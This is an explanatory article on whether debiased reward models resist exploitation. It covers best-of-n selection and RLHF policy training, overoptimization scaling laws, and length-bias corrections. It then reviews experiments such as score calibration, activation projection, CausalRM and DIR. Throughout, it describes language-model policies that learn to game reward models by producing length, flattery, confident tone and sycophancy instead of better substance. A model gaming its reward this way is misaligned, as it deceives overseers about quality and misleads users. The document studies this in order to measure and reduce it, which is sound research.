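# Do debiased reward models resist exploitation under policy optimization?

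## What is a debiased reward model, and what would it mean for one to resist exploitation?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response written by a language model. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores in place of human judgments when training the language model, because people cannot read every response that a training run produces. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is a prominent example of a model trained with it.

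Scores trained this way reflect more than quality. If annotators tended to choose thorough answers, and thorough answers tended to be long, the reward model can end up rewarding length. It can learn to favor flattery, a confident tone and tidy formatting in the same way. A property that raises the score without making the response better is a spurious feature. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the result feature-level exploitation. The language model under training produces more and more of the surface trait because that is easier than improving the substance.

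A debiased reward model is one that has been altered to reduce its reliance on a specific spurious feature. It is fairly easy to show that the alteration worked on a fixed set of responses. That doesn't establish what happens when a search procedure or training run optimizes for high scores under the corrected model, and this is harder to determine.

### How comparisons become scores

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the score. The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

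P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives 95 percent. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method, which is to replace a pretrained language model's final output layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

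The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so comparisons don't determine a score's absolute level. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A cooking answer that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 2. When measuring length bias, a correlation between score and length pooled over many prompts mixes real preferences with these arbitrary offsets. The within-prompt correlation avoids this by comparing only answers to the same prompt.

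The formula also does not represent why an answer was preferred. If the longer answer won because it was more informative, a reward model that rewards information and one that rewards length may fit the data about equally well. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not show which feature mattered. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

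### Where a correction can act

Developers can debias a reward model in four ways. They can change the preference data, for instance by adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better. They can change the training loss or the architecture, by penalizing correlation between score and length or by handling length and quality in separate parts of the network. They can edit the model's internal activations, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) does by using linear probes to find a direction that tracks the unwanted feature and then removing that feature's contribution. Or they can leave the model unchanged and correct its scores afterward, as *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length and using it to adjust each score.

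These methods work in very different ways, but Lamparth and colleagues give a definition loose enough to cover most of them. They approximate the scores on a fixed set of responses as a weighted sum of measurable features, such as length, expressed confidence and flattery. A correction for length is then any change that shrinks the weight on length. The simplest such correction subtracts from each score the original weight on length times the response's length.

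The weight in that definition depends on both the reward model and the collection of responses it scores. The same reward model may therefore have a different weight on length when it scores a different collection, such as policy optimization normally produces.

### How selection and training use the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, the language model before optimization, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With n = 64, the response it keeps is in the top 1 percent of the policy's responses by score nearly half the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47).

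The usual gauge of how hard this pushes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. To compute it, take a response that the optimized policy produces, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling moves the policy by at most

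log n − (n − 1)/n

nats. For n = 64 that is 4.159 − 0.984, or about 3.17. A divergence of 3.17 nats means that the winning responses are, on a geometric average, about 24 times likelier than they were under the reference policy. The quantity grows slowly: raising n from 64 to 60,000 takes it only to about 10.

For years papers treated that expression as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound and gave a small example of how far off it can be. Suppose a model can produce only two answers, with equal probability. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The expression is close to exact when every response is so improbable that n draws will hardly ever contain a duplicate, which is usually true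 of paragraphs of free text but not of one-word answers.

Policy training instead changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score higher than expected, and clips any update that would move the policy too far at once. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt as the expected score. It subtracts this average from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

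Most of the theory concerns an idealized version of both, in which the policy maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where β sets the price of straying. This objective has an exact solution, for which *EXACT* (2026), a paper on tailoring responses to individual users, gives a short derivation. Hold the prompt fixed, write π₀ for the reference policy, and add a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y | x) to zero gives

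r(x, y) − β(log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up. The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well. In words, the best policy is the reference policy's probability times exp(reward/β), normalized. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as a tilt of the reference policy toward high reward. As β shrinks to zero, the tilt grows until only the top-scoring responses remain, out of those the reference policy could have produced.

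A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect on the optimized policy. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally probable under the reference policy, but the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.2 points. With β = 0.1, the optimized policy produces the longer answer about 7 times as often (e² ≈ 7.4). With β = 0.02, it does so about 22,000 times as often.

The same formula shows why comparing a corrected reward model with the original can be misleading. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the policy, since Z(x) absorbs it, but multiplying the scores does. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores as well as their bias. If the corrected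 scores are more bunched together, the policy will drift less at the same β, and part of any apparent improvement may come from weaker optimization.

GRPO partly avoids this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform rescaling within a prompt. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saw this effect in their own training code, where a bonus that doubled the reward of every correct answer in a group had essentially no influence on learning. The closed-form optimum is also only a guide, since PPO-style training and GRPO optimize approximations of the KL-regularized objective, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

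### The gold-reward experiment

To tell whether optimization against a reward model has gone wrong, an experimenter needs a separate measure of quality. Human judgment is the obvious choice, but it is too expensive for a systematic study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true measure of quality, a method much later work has borrowed. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score throughout.

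The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, levelled off and fell, and the stretch after the peak is what the field calls overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy set to zero, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a is the early gain per unit of distance, and b is the drag that eventually outweighs it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where its height is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b as the maximum score.) The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently and peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). According to the paper, its formula cannot hold right at the start, where the slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula was chosen after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested as a prediction at n = 60,000.

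Gao and colleagues connect the coefficient a with ordinary noise. Some of the selection picks responses that the proxy happened to overrate, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute most of b to the proxy's behaviour far from its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy extrapolates that rule to answers so long that it no longer holds. Larger proxies had a smaller b.

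One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a fairly small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

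On these curves, successful debiasing should give a reward model a larger a, a smaller b, or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 1 and that debiasing cuts b from 0.2 to 0.1. At n = 4 the gold gain rises from 0.67 to 0.73, a difference that a small study could easily miss. At n = 64 it rises from 1.15 to 1.46. The uncorrected model peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly n = 1,400, and further optimization makes its outputs worse. At that point the corrected model is still far from its peak.

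KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure across methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain and the same harm. Three nats therefore represent less pressure under PPO than under best-of-n, so a fair comparison tests the corrected and uncorrected reward models under the same method.

The gold model is a more serious weakness, particularly for studying debiasing, because it is itself a reward model. The paper acknowledges that substantial correlation between reward models might keep its results from transferring to real settings. Its setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. If the gold model rewards length, removing a proxy's length bias will lead to outputs with a lower gold score, and debiasing will look harmful. Partly for this reason, studies of debiasing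 often measure the gold reward some other way, as a win rate according to a separate judge or as factual accuracy. These measures have their own blind spots, and a judge can also favor long answers.

The design has still held up well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192. The paper examined the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had found harder to describe cleanly. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, more optimization pressure cannot raise the gold reward further and may lower it. More data helps, but very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log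 M by only 40 percent. This is part of the appeal of debiasing, because a developer who knows that length is not quality can build that knowledge in directly instead of relying on more comparisons.

Raychev and colleagues extended the design to generative reward models, which write out a verdict on two answers instead of assigning numerical scores, and trained creative-writing policies against them. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out story pairs. The more accurate judges often produced weaker policies, which is early evidence that benchmark accuracy alone doesn't show how well a reward model will perform under policy optimization.

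### Three tests of resistance

Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, who call two reward functions unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. Apart from trivial cases, this holds only if both rank all policies in the same order. Any reward model with errors that matter can therefore be exploited somewhere, so resistance can only be a matter of degree, over some range of optimization pressure.

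Three tests measure resistance to exploitation. They follow the framework of Lamparth and colleagues, who compare two policies optimized from the same reference policy with the same β, one against the original reward model and the other against the corrected version.

The gold-reward test checks whether the corrected reward model leads to a higher gold reward, and whether it continues to do so as optimization pressure increases. A result at a single n, or at the end of one training run, is weak evidence. The whole curve matters, because an early advantage can disappear or reverse.

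The targeted-feature test checks whether the correction holds on the policy-induced distribution, meaning the responses the policy produces. A length correction fitted to benchmark answers may be too weak or too strong for the answers the policy gives after optimization. Overcorrection is also a failure, since a policy that answers everything in one short sentence has reversed its length bias rather than removed it.

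The untargeted-feature test checks whether a correction changes features it was not meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Only changes in spurious features count against a method. More accurate answers after a length correction do not, because the correction was meant to produce them.

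Together, the tests distinguish outcomes that a single average would hide. If another spurious feature shifts and the gold reward does not improve, the result is bias substitution, in which the policy replaces one shortcut with another. If the gold reward falls while the other spurious features stay the same, the result is overcorrection, which often means that the corrected feature carried some real information about quality. If the gold reward rises but another spurious feature also shifts, the result is what Lamparth and colleagues call contaminated success. A developer may well accept that trade-off but should know about it, because the next round of training starts from the new bias.

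Even a careful untargeted-feature test covers only the features someone listed, and it usually tracks their averages. A policy could pass on length, confidence and sycophancy and still have drifted toward something nobody thought to measure.

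## Do the gains hold when the reward model picks the best of many samples?

Best-of-n sampling is the least compute-intensive way to test whether a correction holds up under selection, because it requires no policy training. The original and corrected reward models each pick the best of the same n answers, and the experimenter checks which model's picks are better. Most of the published tests concern length. In the most direct of them, Lamparth and colleagues applied two length corrections to the same five reward models and candidate answers. One adjusts the finished score, and the other changes the activations that produce it.

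### Subtracting a length curve from the score

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* treats a score as the sum of the score the answer deserves and a bonus that depends only on its length. It estimates the bonus from how score varies with length across a large batch of answers that the reward model has already scored. The simplest estimate for a 900-character answer is the average score of all answers of roughly that length, but a narrow range of lengths leaves few answers to average, and a wide one blurs the relationship between length and score. The paper therefore favours locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length, counts close neighbours more than distant ones, and reduces the influence of outliers over several rounds. The corrected score is the original score minus the regression's estimate for the answer's length. This needs no new labels or training, and calibrating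 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one CPU.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average, so any systematic difference in score between lengths must be bias. The paper states this assumption for pairs of answers, but the curve pools answers to every prompt in the batch. Some prompts call for long answers, and a reward model may happen to score all answers to those prompts higher. The curve then includes these arbitrary offsets between prompts in its estimate of length bias.

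A toy example shows how removing the overall correlation between score and length can make best-of-n favor short answers. Prompt A has answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and the reward model gives each a score of 1. Prompt B has answers of 400, 500 and 600 tokens, each with a score of 4. Because scores are tied within each prompt, best-of-n picks at random. Across all six answers, the correlation between score and length is 0.88, and a straight-line fit rises by about 0.77 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line leaves prompt A's answers with scores of 0.43, −0.34 and −1.11, and prompt B's with 1.11, 0.34 and −0.43. The pooled correlation is now exactly zero, but best-of-n always picks the shortest answer to each prompt.

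The correction can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose the 300-token answer to prompt A was better and had scored a 2. The refitted line would be slightly flatter, at 0.74 points per 100 tokens, but the 100-token answer would still score about half a point higher after the correction.

An identity from basic statistics explains the pattern:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' averages

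Calibration pushes the left-hand side toward zero, so if the last term is not zero, the within-prompt term has to take the opposite value. In the toy case the two terms end at −0.51 and +0.51, in points times hundreds of tokens. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt term affects what it selects.

### Removing a length direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* corrects the reward model's activation vector h, the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the last layer. For their test on general instructions, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 293 prompts and kept the two longest and two shortest per prompt. They subtracted the average activation of the short answers from that of the long ones and rescaled the difference to get a unit vector p that tracks answer length. The correction replaces h with h − (p·h)p, which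 removes the part of h that lies along p, and the last layer scores what remains.

If the last layer is linear, with r = w·h + b, the corrected score is

r − (w·p)(p·h)

The factor w·p is the average score gap between the long and the short answers, divided by a constant. So the size of the correction depends on how much the reward model favors long answers over short ones to the same prompts. Each prompt contributes equally to both groups, so its offset cancels. In the toy case the gap is zero, so all six scores do not change.

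A different weakness of the method is that the projection can remove some deserved reward along with the bias. Long answers may include more worked steps or cover more of the question than short ones, and the direction p captures these differences as well as length.

### Five reward models and 64 candidates

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Lamparth and colleagues fitted both corrections on one group of prompts and tested them on a separate group of 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K. They used five reward models. Four are recent, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The fifth, built on DeBERTa, is older and strongly biased toward long answers.

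The outcome measure on AlpacaEval is a length-controlled win rate. A language-model judge compares the corrected reward model's picks with the original's, and a statistical adjustment discounts differences in length. A win rate of 50% means the correction made no difference to quality.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
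|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration worked by its own standard, cutting the mean absolute pooled correlation between score and length across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037. But the mean absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The projection reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.035.

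The direction of each length preference is more informative than these averages. Calibration turned three mild preferences for longer answers into preferences for shorter ones, as in the toy case, and it strengthened the Allen model's existing preference for short answers. It did roughly what a developer would want only for DeBERTa, whose within-prompt bias was already large.

If score and length are jointly normal within a prompt, the highest-scoring of 64 candidates differs in length from the average candidate by about 2.3 standard deviations times the correlation between score and length. The original DeBERTa model therefore picks answers about 0.4 standard deviations longer than average. After calibration, the smallest Skywork model picks answers about half a standard deviation shorter than average, a bigger distortion than the one calibration was meant to fix.

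Correlations closer to zero mostly went with better win rates, with two clear exceptions. The smallest Skywork model had the worst within-prompt correlation after calibration, but its win rate still rose slightly. The projection made the Allen model almost neutral on length, but its win rate fell to 46.2 percent, the worst in the table. Removing the length direction may have taken some real information about quality out of the Allen model. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of fixed answer sets, also fell from 79.8 to 77.9 percent when the researchers removed a length direction, a larger drop than for the other three recent models. Another possible explanation is the metric itself. Lamparth and colleagues note that the length-controlled win rate moves with length, so a correction could lower it merely by changing how long the chosen answers are.

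The win rates are all close to 50 percent. Averaged over the five models, the projection wins 51.1 percent of the time and the calibration 49.7 percent. DeBERTa accounts for most of the projection's lead, and without it the projection averages 50.3 percent. Lamparth and colleagues mark nine of the ten win rates as statistically different from 50 percent, using the standard errors that AlpacaEval reports. If each of the 512 prompts counted as a win or a loss, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, which is larger than most of these gaps. That estimate is probably too large, since two versions of a reward model will often choose the same answer, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of one or two points.

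GSM8K offers a cleaner measure, because a math answer is right or wrong whatever its length.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After projection | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Allen, Llama 8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
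| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Mean | | | | 62.06% | 61.20% | 62.76% |

The four recent models had almost no length bias on math before calibration, but calibration made them favor longer answers, the reverse of its effect on AlpacaEval. That can only happen if the fitted curve slopes mostly downward, so that subtracting it raises the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones. Harder problems would produce such a curve, since they take longer to solve and their solutions are more often wrong.

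Each of the two changes in mean accuracy comes mostly from one reward model. DeBERTa gained 3.6 points under projection, or about 29 of the 807 questions, while the average of the other four stayed at 69.4 percent. The Allen model lost 3.6 points under calibration. The projection therefore helps a reward model with a strong length bias but does little for recent ones whose developers had already trained against the bias.

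The same method looks much better in a test on constructed pairs. *One Bias After Another* used a language model to pad correct GSM8K solutions from about 171 words to about 477, then checked whether each reward model still preferred them to incorrect answers. The Allen model did so 56.2 percent of the time before the projection and 75.5 percent after it. When the Allen model chose among 64 natural answers, its accuracy went from 71.5 to 71.3 percent. The most likely reason is that the policy seldom pads its answers that heavily, so the bias can rarely change which answer is chosen.

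A developer who looked only at pooled correlations could have reversed the verdict on the two corrections, discarding the projection and keeping the calibration. On RewardBench 2, the projection raised the Allen model's pooled rank correlation between length and score from 0.369 to 0.441. The researchers had built that projection from math answers, however, so the two settings are not identical.

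The experiment has several limitations. Both papers have the same first two authors, Daniel Fein and Max Lamparth, and report the same runs, so they count as one piece of evidence. The researchers were also testing their own method, which came out ahead. They ran the calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model, though its inventors let users adjust the strength and found that about 1.4 times the standard worked best on one benchmark. A higher strength would probably have made the within-prompt reversals worse, but nobody tested this.

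Lamparth and colleagues did not measure any feature of the chosen answers other than length, although they measured other features in a separate training run with a length penalty. The two clear losses under calibration on AlpacaEval could therefore be due to overcorrection or bias substitution. They also tested only n = 64, so the results don't show whether the projection's small advantage would grow or disappear at larger n.

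### Other debiased reward models

Two more recent projects varied n. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) targets spurious features that nobody has identified in advance. Its method, Crome, adds two kinds of synthetic pairs to the preference data. In the first, a language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one real dimension of quality, such as factual accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In the second, two existing answers appear under an unrelated question, with a tie as the label. Neither answer addresses that question, so any difference in score must come from surface features. Because both answers share a prompt, the arbitrary per-prompt offsets that mislead a pooled length curve cancel out.

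Srivastava and colleagues report that best-of-n selection with Crome consistently beat their baselines as n increased, on prompts from RewardBench, the safety test WildGuardTest and GSM8K. They tried larger values of n because rare spurious features typically appear only in larger samples. For example, a formatting habit found in one answer in a hundred will usually be absent from four candidates but is very likely to appear among 256, where a reward model that overrates it can select that answer. Results on math and safety prompts also depend less on a judge's taste in prose. Crome does not target length in particular, so its success does not show that removing one named bias is enough.

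*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights of the reward model's last layer. For each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, it finds a direction in the activations that varies with that attribute. It then reduces the last layer's reliance on that direction as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on held-out preference data. Given new prompts and answers, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the scores and applies the most relevant edits, without preference labels for those answers.

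They tested one edited reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with candidates from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at n = 16, 64 and 256. By the formula for best-of-n divergence, the upper bound rises from roughly 1.8 nats at n = 16 to 4.5 nats at n = 256. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the winners for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. The edited model's choices were less verbose and less sycophantic than the original's, and comparable in quality.

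That result is useful, since many users would prefer a shorter, less flattering answer of equal quality, but it is modest compared with the same reward model's gains on fixed pairs. The edit had raised its accuracy from 20.3 to 56.1 percent on a test set of human preferences in which style and quality point in opposite directions. Judged quality did not rise, however, when the reward model chose among a policy's own answers. Sycophancy and verbosity both improved, so the two attributes that the judge rated did not trade off against each other, though other features could have changed.

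*BiasReducer* also shares a possible weakness with score calibration. It computes each direction from the covariance between activations and an attribute over many responses to different prompts, which can mix differences between prompts with differences between answers. The accuracy limit gives some protection because it rejects any edit that makes too many comparisons wrong. A within-prompt correlation for each attribute would show directly whether the problem arises.

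Some studies of length bias have run that check. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained reward models with a penalty that discourages dependence on length, sampled 50 responses per prompt, and examined how closely the reward model's ranking followed length as the penalty grew stronger. This measures the length dependence that best-of-n would exploit, but not whether the top-ranked answers were any better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports both the lengths of the answers the reward model selected and a length-controlled win rate. It also found that the relationship between length and score is curved, so a fixed penalty per token will be too large at some lengths and too small at others.

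Score calibration has become a standard comparison. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects five kinds of bias by intervening on selected neurons, uses calibration and a flat length penalty as baselines. Beating calibration may be easy when selecting among responses to the same prompt, since calibrated reward models did worse on average than uncorrected ones on GSM8K. Comparing against the original reward model at the same n is more informative.

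Instead of editing a finished reward model, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) retrain it on counterfactual pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. In some pairs the content stays fixed while the length changes, and in others the length stays fixed while the content gets worse. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the reward model learns about length from the kind of comparison used to pick the best of many samples. However, their main experiments test the corrected reward model only on fixed benchmarks and under PPO, so they don't show how it chooses among samples from an unchanged policy.

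## Do the gains hold when a policy is trained against the reward model?

Policy training can exploit a reward model more thoroughly than best-of-n sampling can. Over many updates, the policy can shift toward text that would almost never appear among 64 samples, so a bias triggered too rarely to affect best-of-n selection can still shape what the policy learns.

Most published comparisons between policies trained against debiased and standard reward models concern length. Two recent papers give the most detailed comparisons, one for a method that tries to filter out spurious features without naming them, and the other for a method that removes a feature the developer names.

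### CausalRM

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model for developers who cannot list the spurious features in advance. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the whole activation vector, but CausalRM compresses that vector into two shorter ones, of 128 and 512 numbers, and uses only the 128 for the score. A second scoring head learns to predict human preferences from the 512, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. If this works, length, flattery and similar traits end up among the 512 numbers, where they cannot affect the score.

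The math experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy against each reward model three times, using one epoch of PPO per run. The gold reward was the share of final answers that were correct, so it didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

| Reward model | GSM8K and MATH | Five other math test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
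| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM finished more than 6 points ahead of the standard reward model in both columns. Training against the standard model produced small average gains but lowered accuracy on harder problems. Accuracy rose from 80.4 to 85.5 percent on GSM8K, but fell from 53.3 to 50.1 on the competition problems in MATH and from 54.5 to 50.3 on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers. Training against CausalRM improved the starting policy on all seven test sets.

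Yang and colleagues also tracked accuracy and each reward model's own score through training. Accuracy fell to varying degrees under the other reward models, but under CausalRM it kept moving with the predicted reward. The overoptimization pattern that Gao and colleagues described therefore appeared in the standard arm but not in the debiased one. Because PPO normalized the rewards in these runs, differences in the spread of the scores probably explain little of the gap.

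It is less clear that debiasing caused the gains. GoalRM trains the network's activations to separate good answers from bad ones, without explicitly trying to isolate spurious features. It still achieved about three-quarters of CausalRM's advantage over the standard model on GSM8K and MATH, and more than four-fifths on the other sets. CausalRM is also more accurate on fixed preference pairs, by 2.2 points on familiar math data and 2.6 on new data, so some of its lead may simply come from being a better reward model.

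The evidence on length is at least consistent with the debiasing explanation. The other reward models favored shorter math solutions, the reverse of the usual bias, while CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length. But that test scored a fixed set of answers rather than answers written by the trained policies.

For dialogue, the policy was a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, again with one epoch of PPO. Qwen3-Max judged answers from the two trained policies. The training preferences and one set of test prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On those prompts, CausalRM's policy won 54.8 percent of comparisons with the standard arm and lost 12.1 percent, with the rest tied. On four other sets of prompts, it won 51.3 percent and lost 16.1 percent. It also won more often than it lost under two other judges, though with Kimi-k2.5 its loss rate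 on the Anthropic prompts doubled to 24.4 percent. The judging prompt called for the answer most people would prefer and included no adjustment for length.

The size of the dialogue gain is also uncertain because two results in the same paper conflict. A bootstrap analysis puts CausalRM's margin over the standard arm (wins minus losses) between 17.2 and 27.7 points. The main results show a margin of at least 28.2 points on each of the six benchmarks, so no average of them could fall within that interval. Both calculations favor CausalRM, but either at least one contains an error or they use different data.

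The paper's sycophancy test does not show what happens under PPO either. The researchers added a stock agreeable opening to the preference data, trained separate reward models on that data and measured their accuracy on preference pairs. CausalRM lost much less accuracy than the standard model, but the dialogue policies described above learned from reward models trained on the clean data.

### DIR

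*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead has the developer name the feature. For length, its method, DIR, trains a small classifier to predict which of two answers is longer from the difference between their activations. DIR penalizes the reward model more heavily the more information about length its activations contain. The penalty estimates an upper bound on mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another, so it can detect curved relationships that a plain correlation misses.

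The correction was mild. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of fixed answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 for the standard reward model to 0.468 for the corrected one. This correlation is pooled across prompts, so it is weak evidence about comparisons within a prompt.

The standard reward model in the PPO runs was the public Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Li and colleagues trained two policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences, and a Llama-3-8B model that had been trained only to imitate example answers. Each run made one pass over 20,000 prompts, or about 156 batches of 128. The updates changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which limits how much the policy can change.

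| Measure | Policy | Standard | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, nine benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.31% | 66.20% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 56.94% | 59.25% |
| MT-Bench win rate over the starting policy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.25% | 56.88% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 49.38% | 56.25% |
| AlpacaEval win rate over GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.21% | 19.66% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 3.93% | 5.46% |
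| AlpacaEval win rate over GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.38% | 31.30% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 10.19% | 9.50% |

DIR leads in seven of the eight rows. On the ArenaHard prompts, its Llama-3.1 policy wrote shorter answers after training (679 tokens, down from 754), and a Qwen3 judge still preferred them 54.3 percent of the time. Length still helps these policies on AlpacaEval, since controlling for it cuts the DIR policy's win rate by more than a third.

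The accuracy gain is more fragile than the average suggests. On Llama-3.1, three of the nine benchmarks supply 88 percent of DIR's lead: RACE (reading comprehension), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and TriviaQA (factual questions). TriviaQA accuracy rose from 32.6 percent before PPO to 49.0 after training against the standard reward model and 55.9 after training against DIR's, while RACE accuracy fell from 66.5 percent to 53.9 and 62.0 respectively. A short run on a small set of weights is unlikely to add or erase that much knowledge. The swings seem more likely to come from changes in how the policy formats its answers, which affect whether the scoring script finds them.

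Without TriviaQA, the averages are 66.6 percent for the starting policy, 65.1 for the standard arm and 67.5 for DIR. DIR still scores higher than the standard arm, mainly because the standard arm fell below the starting policy. On MT-Bench, the Llama-3.1 gap is nine of 160 judgments. The paper reports no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of either gap would appear again in a second run.

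Li and colleagues plot the reward, the KL divergence and the size of the policy updates over training, but they report the gold measures only at the end of the epoch. DIR's policy reached the highest reward, which means little because each reward model has its own scale.

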